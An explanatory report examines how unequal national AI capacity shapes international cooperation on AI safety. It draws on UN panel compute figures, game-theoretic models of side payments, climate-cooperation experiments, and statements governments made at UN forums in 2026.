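# How uneven global AI capacity affects international cooperation on AI safety

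## What is unequal about AI capacity, and what does safety cooperation involve?

In international cooperation on AI safety, governments work together to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. This became an organized diplomatic effort in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Since then governments have held further summits, commissioned scientific assessments, linked their testing bodies and negotiated a treaty. A safety regime is a set of shared rules, tests, reports and institutions, and so far only parts of one exist.

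Governments are very unequal in AI capacity, meaning their ability to build, run, adapt, test and regulate AI systems. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, and most other countries use systems that they cannot build or inspect. A common worry is that this gap undermines cooperation, because governments without capacity may see little point in supporting rules that others wrote, and may be unable to apply the rules they do support. This is plausible but unproven, and some of the strongest resistance to common rules has come from countries with the most AI capacity.

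Discussions of the gap in AI capacity usually contrast the Global North, meaning the richer industrialised countries, with the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) prefer "Global Majority" for much the same regions as the Global South, and define it by economic marginalisation and race. These are political labels that don't measure AI capacity and correspond poorly to it.

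### Five layers of capacity

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the broadest recent survey of the gap in AI capacity. Forty experts published it that July under a General Assembly mandate. The panel divides capacity into infrastructure, talent and governance. For safety purposes, it helps to divide it more finely, into compute, skilled people, models, everyday use, and the ability to test and regulate.

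The best-known figure on unequal AI capacity is for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. When the panel's report came out, The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reported that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems. The panel itself made a narrower claim: in 2025, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was in the rest of the world. These percentages show where the known clusters are located, but not who owns or uses them, or which of them trained the leading models.

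The panel took the shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who compiled a list of about 500 systems from company announcements, existing rankings and web searches. Their data end in March 2025. They estimate that the list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs in a public database of models. They still believe the split between countries is broadly representative, but warn that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since customers abroad can rent it through the cloud.

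A newer estimate uses customs records instead of announcements. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, nearly double their share in the UN report. So "about 80%" is probably a safer summary of the two countries' combined share than "about 90%". The concentration shows no sign of easing, since the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

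The figure for China is the least certain. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

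AI capacity is distributed differently when measured by ownership rather than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A country can therefore host a large data centre and have little say over it. Ownership and location also differ throughout the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss-based companies to nine positions in that chain but finds only one on Swiss territory, while Vietnamese firms hold one position and Vietnamese territory hosts four. The report notes that neither kind of link establishes government control.

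Figures on skilled people are poorer. The most recent ranking puts China and the United States well ahead in top researchers. The Economist compiled it with data from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and it appears in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. The ranking counts people where they work, which matters because many of them move. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. A Nigerian engineer who takes a job in California adds to the American total and leaves the Nigerian government with one fewer engineer it could hire.

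The United Nations panel relies on a count of notable models from Stanford University's AI Index. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Companies made 91% of the total. "Notable" is a broader category than frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a count of frontier models alone would include even fewer from the rest of the world. Open-weight models reduce this inequality somewhat. Anyone with enough compute can download and run one, and can adapt it to a local language or health service, but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

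Everyday use is much less unequal. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The shares were 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The divide is usually described as widening, and it did grow in percentage points, from 10.6 in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), to 12.6 by mid-2026. But the ratio barely changed, with people in the North about 1.75 times as likely to use these tools in the earlier period and about 1.78 times as likely in the later one.

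The ability to test and regulate matters most for a safety regime, but the data on it are the vaguest. The United Nations panel judges that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, but it gives no number. On regulation, it cites a UN trade and development agency finding that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Okolo and Raji counted 13 African countries with a strategy or a draft policy in July 2025. A strategy is weak evidence of regulatory ability, since a ministry can publish one without employing anyone who could examine a model. Money alone would not close the gap, because a government with good staff can still lack access. Developers design most safety tests of their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

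### Six countries on the five layers

The panel calls capacity "currently undermeasured", so countries can be placed only roughly. Even a rough placement shows that they do not divide neatly into the two blocs.

Okolo and Raji include China in the Global Majority but treat it as the notable exception. China is second only to the United States in compute and models, it has one of the two largest pools of top researchers, and its AI platforms reportedly have hundreds of millions of users. It has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. Its position does not resemble that of a typical developing country on any of the five layers.

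India has less compute and fewer models, but it has people who build and use AI. Okolo and Raji list Bangalore as an emerging AI hub, Indian developers are building open-weight models, and clinics have used AI to screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease. In January 2025, the government announced an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks.

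The United Arab Emirates has the world's highest rate of everyday AI use, at 73.3% in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the American rate of 33.0%, according to a report on Microsoft's figures by the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026). The country has its own open-weight model family, Falcon, but like nearly every other country it depends on foreign-designed chips. Heavy use of AI also does not indicate whether a government can test it.

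Brazil and Kenya look more like the standard picture. São Paulo is another of the emerging hubs, and Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024. Kenya has an AI strategy and a 2023 bill that would license AI and robotics, though critics consider the bill narrow and hard to enforce. Only 37% of people in Africa are online, compared with 67% worldwide. Still, the UN panel cites studies in Kenya in which AI support for health workers improved patients' outcomes.

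Norway is rich but has no frontier developer, and it shares the remaining 18% of compute with Japan, India and everyone else. Nearly half of its working-age population uses generative AI. If the UN panel is right about advanced economies, a government like Norway's may be closer to Kenya's than to the US government in its ability to test a frontier model itself. Unlike Kenya, Norway could afford to buy the missing expertise, provided that a developer granted access.

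If a study finds that "the South" resists or supports some agreement, the reason could therefore be capacity, income, alliances or colonial history, and readers cannot tell which from the label.

### What cooperation requires of a country

Governments cooperate on AI safety in roughly six ways, and each requires different things of those who take part.

Declarations require the least capacity of any form of safety cooperation, since a government needs an invitation and a delegation but no technical staff. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and promised to work together on it. The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Even so, the United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

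Joining a scientific assessment also takes little capacity, since a country needs only one qualified person to fill a seat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, China, India and Kenya. They gave technical feedback only, and the report endorses no policy. Supplying evidence is harder. Research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, so harms in a country with few researchers can go unrecorded even when that country has an adviser on the panel.

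Joint testing is much more demanding. In the main example, the international network of AI safety institutes, members examine models together and compare methods. To contribute fully, a country needs evaluation capacity, which means staff, compute, methods, language skills and access to the model. Countries with little compute can still contribute, because models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text, and finding such failures takes people who know the language. In one case the UN panel gives, machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

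To help write and apply technical standards, such as those of the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, a country needs experts who can take part in the drafting and people who can check whether products conform. A government can skip the drafting and adopt the finished standard, but others will have shaped it to their own circumstances, and the government will still need people to check products.

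The obstacles to incident reporting are mostly legal and administrative. European Union law will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents. A small country that wanted the same would need a law that reaches foreign providers, an office to receive the reports, and someone able to tell a serious failure from a trivial one. Developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use them, so much of the work of noticing harm falls to people in the places where it occurs.

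Binding treaties can give any of these duties legal force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. It is also open to countries outside Europe and mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must provide for risk assessment, remedies and oversight in their domestic systems and report on what they have done. A low-capacity state would need working institutions as well as lawyers to comply.

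### Signing, being able to comply, and complying

That convention binds a state only once the state has ratified it, not when it signs. A government that signs may also lack the capacity to comply, or have it and still fail to comply.

Buy-in, as distinct from signing a text, means willingness to join a safety regime and carry out what was agreed. Suppose that two governments agree to report serious AI incidents to a shared database, and neither does. The first intends to report, but it has no office for the job and no legal power over the foreign company whose chatbot caused an incident. The second has a well-staffed institute and several large developers at home, but it decides that reporting would embarrass them. Only the second lacks buy-in, though an outsider who looks only at the database cannot tell the two apart.

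Governments can also comply with rules they have not formally agreed to. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels Effect", in which European Union standards spread to countries that had no part in writing them. A government may follow such rules because of market pressure, so its compliance is poor evidence that it supports them.

Arguments about cooperation rely heavily on signatures, partly because they are easy to count, while compliance is much harder to observe. The United Nations panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument but little measurement of their real-world effects. Some have no measurement tools, and others track only inputs. Where a poor country falls short, the most informative test of whether missing resources are the cause would be to supply the staff, access or compute it lacks and see whether it then complies.

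## How could unequal capacity weaken or strengthen cooperation?

A gap in AI capacity could affect cooperation in at least five ways. Different priorities, fear of being locked out and inability to comply would weaken it. Demand for protection from risks created in other countries would strengthen it, and dependence on a powerful supplier could do either. Several of these would lead a country to stay outside an agreement or do little after joining, so it helps to identify other evidence that would distinguish them.

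### Five mechanisms

Governments with little AI capacity may worry about other harms. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which groups risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. These include electronic waste, data centres that threaten water supplies, unemployment, unequal access to AI and the erosion of native knowledge. An agreement about dangerous capabilities in frontier models would address very few of these. If different priorities keep a government away, it should show little interest in such an agreement even when joining is free, and more interest once negotiators add the harms it worries about.

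A government may also fear that rules written now will lock latecomers out. A licence requirement for large training runs has no effect today in a country where nobody trains large models, but it makes starting later more expensive. Latecomers already face a legal barrier, since China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, according to Okolo and Raji. The fear of being locked out is probably strongest in countries with serious ambitions to build AI, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, and weaker in those with the least capacity. Governments with this fear are likely to object more to limits on training, chips and open-weight models than to duties such as incident reporting, and exemptions for latecomers would probably reduce their objections.

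Other governments would comply but lack the capacity. In cybersecurity, donors have long scored national institutions to decide where help should go, and the most widely used scoring model has been deployed more than 120 times in over 85 countries. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) argues that such scores reveal little about whether protection reaches anyone. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, yet a domestic worker recorded by a smart camera in Amman may not know of any authority that would take her complaint. The paper's fieldwork concerns smart homes, but a law on AI incident reports could fail in the same way.

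A government that lacks the capacity to comply fully will probably meet the duties that take few resources and miss those that take many. It may still sign an agreement readily, especially if it expects nobody to check.

Dependence on a powerful supplier can strengthen or weaken cooperation, because it gives the supplier's home government leverage. That government could make access to chips or models conditional on its safety rules, or it could press customer countries to stay out of an agreement it dislikes. If dependence is shaping a country's position, that position should follow that of its main supplier's government and shift when the country finds another supplier. Some governments will hedge by joining rival groups or initiatives to avoid depending on one power.

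Finally, a model trained in California can harm people in Nairobi. The less a government can do to test or block such a model itself, the more it gains from rules that bind the developer. If this is right, low-capacity countries will be among the strongest supporters of binding rules, and resistance will come from countries with many developers. However, because the duties would fall on somebody else, this support reveals little about what the same government would do if the rules burdened it.

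One government can face several of these pressures at once. It might want limits on the company that supplies AI to its hospitals but also fear losing the service. It would then probably support limits in a large United Nations vote, where it is one of many, and say less in direct talks with the supplier's government.

### Agreements that must enforce themselves

Some of these mechanisms change what a government gains from an agreement, and others change what it gives up. Economists developed a theory of environmental treaties that covers both. No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or carry it out, so an agreement lasts only if each member prefers to stay in. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), one of the best-known treatments of the idea, presents two models of such treaties.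 In both, when many countries share a resource, treaties do little better than no cooperation.

A country's decision to take part comes down to one condition:

*B* − *C* + *T* ≥ *F*

*B* is the harm the country avoids as a member, and *C* is its cost of complying. *T* is any payment it receives for joining (negative if it pays). *F* is the harm it would still avoid if it stayed out while the other members kept cooperating.

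Different priorities make *B* small, while inability raises *C* and fear of lock-in adds future costs to it. If the United States and China restrained their developers, Kenya would be safer whether or not it had joined the agreement, so *B* and *F* would rise together. Kenya's demand for protection is therefore a reason to want the agreement to exist, but it is a reason to bear costs only if Kenya's membership changes what the others do.

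Staying out and enjoying *F* is called free riding. The temptation to do so can keep agreements very small, as Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge show in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (2008). In their simplest case, all countries are identical, each unit of pollution does every country the same harm, and the cost of cutting pollution rises with the square of the cut. If units are chosen so that a country on its own cuts 1 unit, each member of a coalition of *n* countries cuts *n* units, because it takes the harm to all *n* into account.

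If one member leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit, which saves it (*n*² − 1)/2. But its own cut shrinks by *n* − 1 units, and the remaining *n* − 1 members each cut 1 unit less because they have one country fewer to consider, so the country that left suffers from 2(*n* − 1) units of extra pollution. With four members, leaving saves a country 7.5 and the extra pollution costs it 6, so somebody leaves. With three, the gain and the loss are both 4, and the coalition holds. No coalition larger than three is stable, however many countries share the problem.

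The limit of three depends on those assumptions. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a different model and finds that full cooperation cannot be sustained even among three countries on some problems, but can be sustained among 200 on others. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge also assume that every country that signs complies fully, so their model excludes countries that sign but are unable to comply.

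Free riding threatens only some kinds of cooperation. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) distinguishes free-riding problems from coordination problems, in which each party wants to do what the others do. A common format for AI test results might be a coordination problem, since a laboratory gains little from using a format that nobody else can read. A country might fail to adopt such a format because it has no laboratory, but it would have no reason to free ride. A limit on training more powerful models could invite free riding, because a developer could gain by ignoring it while its rivals complied.

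### When payments can widen an agreement

Side payments, which are transfers that make joining worthwhile for a country that would otherwise stay out, do nothing to reduce free riding among identical countries, because every country has the same reason to leave and none has a reason to pay the others to stay. In his 1999 article, Barrett wrote that payments "by themselves have virtually no effect" when an agreement has to rely on credible enforcement, citing an unpublished draft of his own paper, "International Cooperation for Sale".

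Barrett's 2001 version makes an exception for very unequal countries, among which an agreement with payments can sustain far more cooperation than one without. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge explain that when countries are similar, a member can be tempted to leave and wait for an offer of payment. When countries are very unequal, some would clearly never join unpaid, so the countries that care most know that waiting is useless and pay them to join.

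Fujita (2006), in *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"*, objects that Barrett's solution requires a condition that usually does not hold. But Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, like Barrett, found that inequality can make payments work, and their model lets countries choose any level of emissions, whereas Barrett's lets them choose only between polluting and abating.

They also found that the effect of payments depends on how countries differ. When countries differ only in how much harm they suffer from pollution, payments can bring in more members as the difference grows, and one or two badly affected countries do all the paying. When countries differ only in the cost of cutting pollution, payments add little. As the agreement grows, countries with low costs have more reason to leave, and the money available to keep them does not rise as fast.

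This is a problem for the idea of paying countries to cooperate on AI safety, because the most obvious difference between countries with unequal AI capacity is how much compliance costs them. A country without testers or a regulator has to hire the testers and set up the regulator before it can do what the United States or China could do with existing staff. For payments to achieve much in this model, frontier states would also have to be harmed more than others when low-capacity states fail to comply, which may be true for only some duties.

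### A worked example

Suppose an agreement requires a low-capacity state to report AI incidents and act against criminals who misuse open-weight models on its territory. Compliance would cost the state 5. It would save that state 2 in avoided harm and save each of two frontier states 4. These numbers are invented, and they count only the effects of this one state's compliance, so *F* is zero.

Without a payment, the state would lose 3 by joining, so it stays out, even though the total benefit of 10 is twice the cost. A payment of more than 3 would make joining worthwhile. The two frontier states gain 8 between them if it joins, so any transfer between 3 and 8 can leave all three better off, provided that each frontier state pays less than 4.

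A promise of later payment is worth less to a low-capacity state than the same payment up front, because the promise may be broken. Suppose the frontier states promise to pay 6 after the low-capacity state complies, and the low-capacity state thinks the chance they will pay is *p*. It accepts only if 2 − 5 + 6*p* ≥ 0, so *p* must be at least 50%. A history of broken promises could push *p* below 50% and lead the state to refuse, even though the offer is twice the 3 it needs.

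More generally, *p* must be at least 3 divided by the size of the promise. A promise of 4 requires 75% confidence, while one of 8 requires only 37.5%. Distrust therefore makes cooperation more expensive. Neither frontier state would pay 6 alone, because it would lose 2. The most either could pay alone is 4, which persuades only a recipient with at least 75% confidence. Anything larger requires both to pay, and each would prefer that the other did. If they are the United States and China, sharing the bill would itself require a difficult international agreement. Barrett saw the same shift in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, where the harder task became getting rich countries to pay poor ones.

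Paying in advance would shift the risk from the low-capacity state to the payers. They would pay 6 for a possible gain of 8, so they would need to be at least 75% confident of compliance. *Financial Transfers*, a working paper on climate agreements from the New Zealand research institute Motu, concludes that if countries cannot commit to payments beforehand, they cooperate most when the recipient is paid after committing its investment but before its emissions results are known. The equivalent compromise for AI might be to pay a country once it has hired its testers, without waiting for their first report.

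If shared testing facilities and training cut the state's cost of compliance from 5 to 1, it would gain 1 by complying and would need no further promises. Cash, by contrast, leaves the cost at 5, so the state has a reason to stop complying when the money stops.

The example depends on the low-capacity state's compliance being worth 4 to each frontier state. If it were worth only 1, the total benefit would be 4 against a cost of 5. No affordable payment would then bring the state in, and the three would be no worse off without it. Its compliance is plausibly worth little for rules on training frontier models, since almost nobody trains them in low-capacity countries. It is more likely to be worth a lot for action against criminals, who can operate from anywhere.

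For the largest risks, payments may even need to go in the other direction, from poorer countries to frontier states. If a frontier state's restraint would protect a hundred poorer countries, then under the theory those countries would pay for it, although they have the least money. They can instead offer access to their markets or a vote in an international body.

### Experiments with unequal players

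Several experiments have tested whether unequal players can cooperate against a shared danger. Many use a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. In each of ten rounds, six players each put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the danger passes and the players keep their remaining money. If it falls short, they will probably lose that money.

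Their 2011 version had 57 groups and introduced rich and poor players. Rich players had €40 to spend and another €60 at stake, while poor players had €20 and €30. A group that missed the €120 target faced a 90% chance of losing the money at stake. All the groups of six rich players reached the target, as did 60% of the mixed groups, but no group of six poor players did. Six poor players could reach it only by giving all the money they had to spend, so the group failed if even one of them held anything back. Of all the groups in the experiments, these come closest to being unable, rather than unwilling, to cooperate.

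Some groups also had to collect €60 by the fifth round or risk smaller losses along the way. Under this rule, three of nine poor groups and two-thirds of the mixed groups succeeded. Rich players in mixed groups gave more than those in all-rich groups, which had not happened without the early deadline. The mixed groups' final success improved only slightly, but a near deadline seemed to make the rich more willing to cover for the poor.

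Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game with 240 students in Magdeburg. A group that missed the €120 target had a 50% chance of losing everything. A computer chose for the players in the first three rounds, which left three players in each unequal group with €40 and three with €28. Five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups. With so few groups, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time if inequality had no effect, so this is weak evidence that inequality made groups less likely to reach the target.

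Communication made a larger difference. When players could make non-binding pledges about their contributions, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded. Among the unequal groups, rich members of successful groups gave €3.17 on average in the first round that players controlled, against €2.06 in groups that failed. The researchers conclude that early giving by the rich was decisive, but they did not assign rich players to give early, so groups whose rich members gave more at the start may have differed in other ways too. Poor players were more likely than rich players to agree that the rich should contribute more (90% against 62%).

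Neither experiment let one player pay another. *Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2021) added that option in a study with 840 students in Beijing. Each group had one rich player and five poor ones, and the rich player started with five times as much money as each poor player. In half the groups, the rich player could pay into a fund that went to the poor players in proportion to what each had contributed. The success rate was about 22% without the fund and 70% with it. Poor players gave between 32% and 40% of their starting money without the fund, and between 58% and 70% with it.

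This is the best experimental support for side payments, but three features of the design probably make it too encouraging for AI. First, the rich player paid into the fund before the poor players chose, so the poor players did not have to trust a promise, as the state in the worked example does. Second, cutting emissions cost the rich player two or three times as much as the poor ones, so the payments moved the work to where it was cheaper. In AI safety, the low-capacity country may be the more expensive place to do the work. Third, when rich players could pay others, their direct contributions fell from between 45% and 68% of their starting money to between 4% and 13%. The climate benefits equally from a tonne of carbon saved anywhere, but a frontier state that paid for incident reporting abroad and relaxed the rules for its own developers could leave the world less safe.

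Unlike governments, the students in all three experiments had no voters, allies or industry to answer to, and they learned only at the start of the session whether they were rich or poor. Milinski's group suspected that people from developing countries would have contributed even less in the poor role. The fixed payoffs are at least as serious a limitation. Every player knew the target, the odds and the size of the loss, none of which anybody knows for AI. No player stood to gain from the danger, as a leading AI company might, or depended on another player for a service that could be withdrawn. The experiments therefore help show how willing people are to share a known burden, but they provide almost no evidence about lock-in or dependence.

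Computer models can relax some of these limits. *Climate policies under wealth inequality* (Vasconcelos, Santos and colleagues, 2014) simulated a population in which 20% of countries are rich, with four times the wealth of the rest. Countries meet in groups of six, and each tends to copy others that are doing better. Groups succeed much more often when the risk of disaster is set above about 20%, but that risk stays fixed however well countries cooperate.

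*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) models a risk that falls as cooperation succeeds. Cooperation persists in the model, even though the lower risk could lead countries to relax. The simulated population of 200 spends most of its time near a state in which about 83% of rich and 78% of poor countries contribute and the remaining risk is below 10%.

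That result depends on whom the countries copy. When rich countries copy only the rich and poor countries only the poor, the rich keep contributing, but the share of poor countries that contribute falls to about 25%. A moderate preference for copying one's own group does no harm and can help slightly. A few poor countries that contribute regardless of what others do can offset much of the damage from separation. If governments behave at all like this, a split into two blocs that ignore each other's experience would harm AI safety cooperation more than unequal wealth alone would.

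## What do governments with little AI capacity ask for?

Governments with little AI capacity mostly ask for help building it and a say in the rules. They agree much less about whether anyone should slow or restrict frontier AI. Most of the evidence dates from 2026, when the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July and the Security Council discussed the risks of frontier AI in September.

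### The submissions to the Global Dialogue

Before the UN Global Dialogue, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency. Capacity-building means help with skills, infrastructure or institutions, so that a country can use or govern AI itself.

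ITU's published ranking doesn't separate richer governments from poorer ones, so it doesn't show whether poor governments want capacity more than safety. ITU also doesn't report how many governments replied or how far ahead capacity-building was. Rich governments may have helped push capacity-building up the ranking, since some of them run aid programmes for it.

The questionnaire also didn't make respondents choose between safety and capacity-building. It asked them to pick up to four of seven themes as priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", according to the submission from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, which reproduces the question. A government could pick both, and the ranking probably counts how often each group picked a theme. The phrase about active engagement may also have steered governments towards themes they could do something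 about. A ministry in Dhaka, for example, can run a training programme but can't do much to make a frontier model safer.

The two themes also overlap. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Most of its seven requests concern money, data, technology and training. But the South Centre also wants developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, and it lists the ability to test and verify AI systems among the gaps to close. A government that wanted its own testers could have picked either theme. The South Centre's request for "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation would be harder to reconcile with a single set of binding rules for frontier AI.

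Civil society groups from the same regions put more weight on limits. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks for agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that all countries would treat as unacceptable. The coalition's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) asks for money to test systems in local languages before anyone uses them in welfare, health, education or policing. The Global Digital Justice Forum, another civil society coalition, also chose safety as a priority. Its submission (2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on growing evidence of harm. Governments and other respondents may therefore differ as much because of their roles as because of the wealth of their countries.

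Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it with four priorities, starting with safety. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate them, according to UN's *Setting the Scene*, a machine transcript of the session. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas of emerging convergence that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later listed: AI's promise for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four covers testing or limiting frontier models. Such lists tend to contain what almost nobody opposes, so we can't tell from the omission who had doubts.

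### What governments said in September 2026

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's General Assembly, up from five statements four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments, including two rich ones, Japan and South Korea.

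Türkiye and Barbados wanted common rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that every state should have the chance to shape rules for a technology that will affect them all. Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, then co-hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres urged governments there to begin talks on a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Hosting a summit takes more money and staff than giving a speech, so it is somewhat better evidence that Barbados cares about the subject.

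South Africa also wanted a common framework. Before its foreign minister spoke, the country was seeking a General Assembly statement that would commit governments to developing one (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*). In October it called for a global treaty on military AI and autonomous weapons (Patel, 2026, *SA calls for global treaty to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons*).

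The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had little part in writing. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes her as rejecting a role for them as "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". A 2024 UN report supports her complaint. It found that only seven countries, all of them developed, belonged to every major AI governance initiative, according to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025).

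Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed capacity-building fund and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister made a similar link. These governments may be able to bargain with their minerals, even though they have few chips and no frontier models. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Jahangir and Hendrix do not quote it demanding limits on AI.

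Pakistan had the most developed position on slowing frontier AI. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must keep control of AI and limit "the speed and nature" of its future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). But Dar also warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back, a safety agenda could become a way to exclude those others from the technology. Dar proposed making these decisions in UN forums open to every country. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that Pakistan returned to the Council in November to ask for guardrails on military AI and human control over nuclear weapons.

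This fear of being locked out comes with a condition that negotiators could try to meet. A pause on training the most powerful models would restrict the United States and China far more than Pakistan, while controls on exporting chips would do the reverse. A government in Pakistan's position could support the pause and oppose the controls without contradicting itself, even if their sponsors defended both as safety measures.

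Nigeria and Argentina resisted putting risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, who acknowledged that AI could help wage war but stressed its uses in health care, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. Their reasons seem to differ. Shettima worried that Nigeria would miss the benefits, while Milei objected to giving governments power over what other people may create.

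India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them. A government could interpret that right as ruling out an international limit on training, but it would still allow shared tests or incident reports.

France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The sharpest division was between the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI capacity. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to the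 Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

### Public opinion

Public concern about AI doesn't closely follow national income either. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned, more excited, or equally both. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil, compared with 16% in South Korea, which is much richer than Brazil and has far more AI capacity.

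In Pew's survey of 25 countries, only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of Americans, Germans and Japanese. Pew interviewed people in Kenya and India in person, because online surveys in poorer countries often over-represent educated city dwellers. But none of the 25 countries was in the World Bank's low-income group, and a question about daily life is weak evidence of what people think about catastrophic risks or international rules. The survey also predates the AI incidents of 2026.

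### Whose risks count?

Critics argue that frontier safety reflects the worries of rich countries and neglects harms that people elsewhere already suffer. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), point to the devalued labour behind AI training and to the minerals, land, energy and water that the industry takes from the South. They consider the emerging AI order illegitimate and say the many AI summits have failed to deal with these problems. They also want to apply to AI the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty but richer ones carry more of it.

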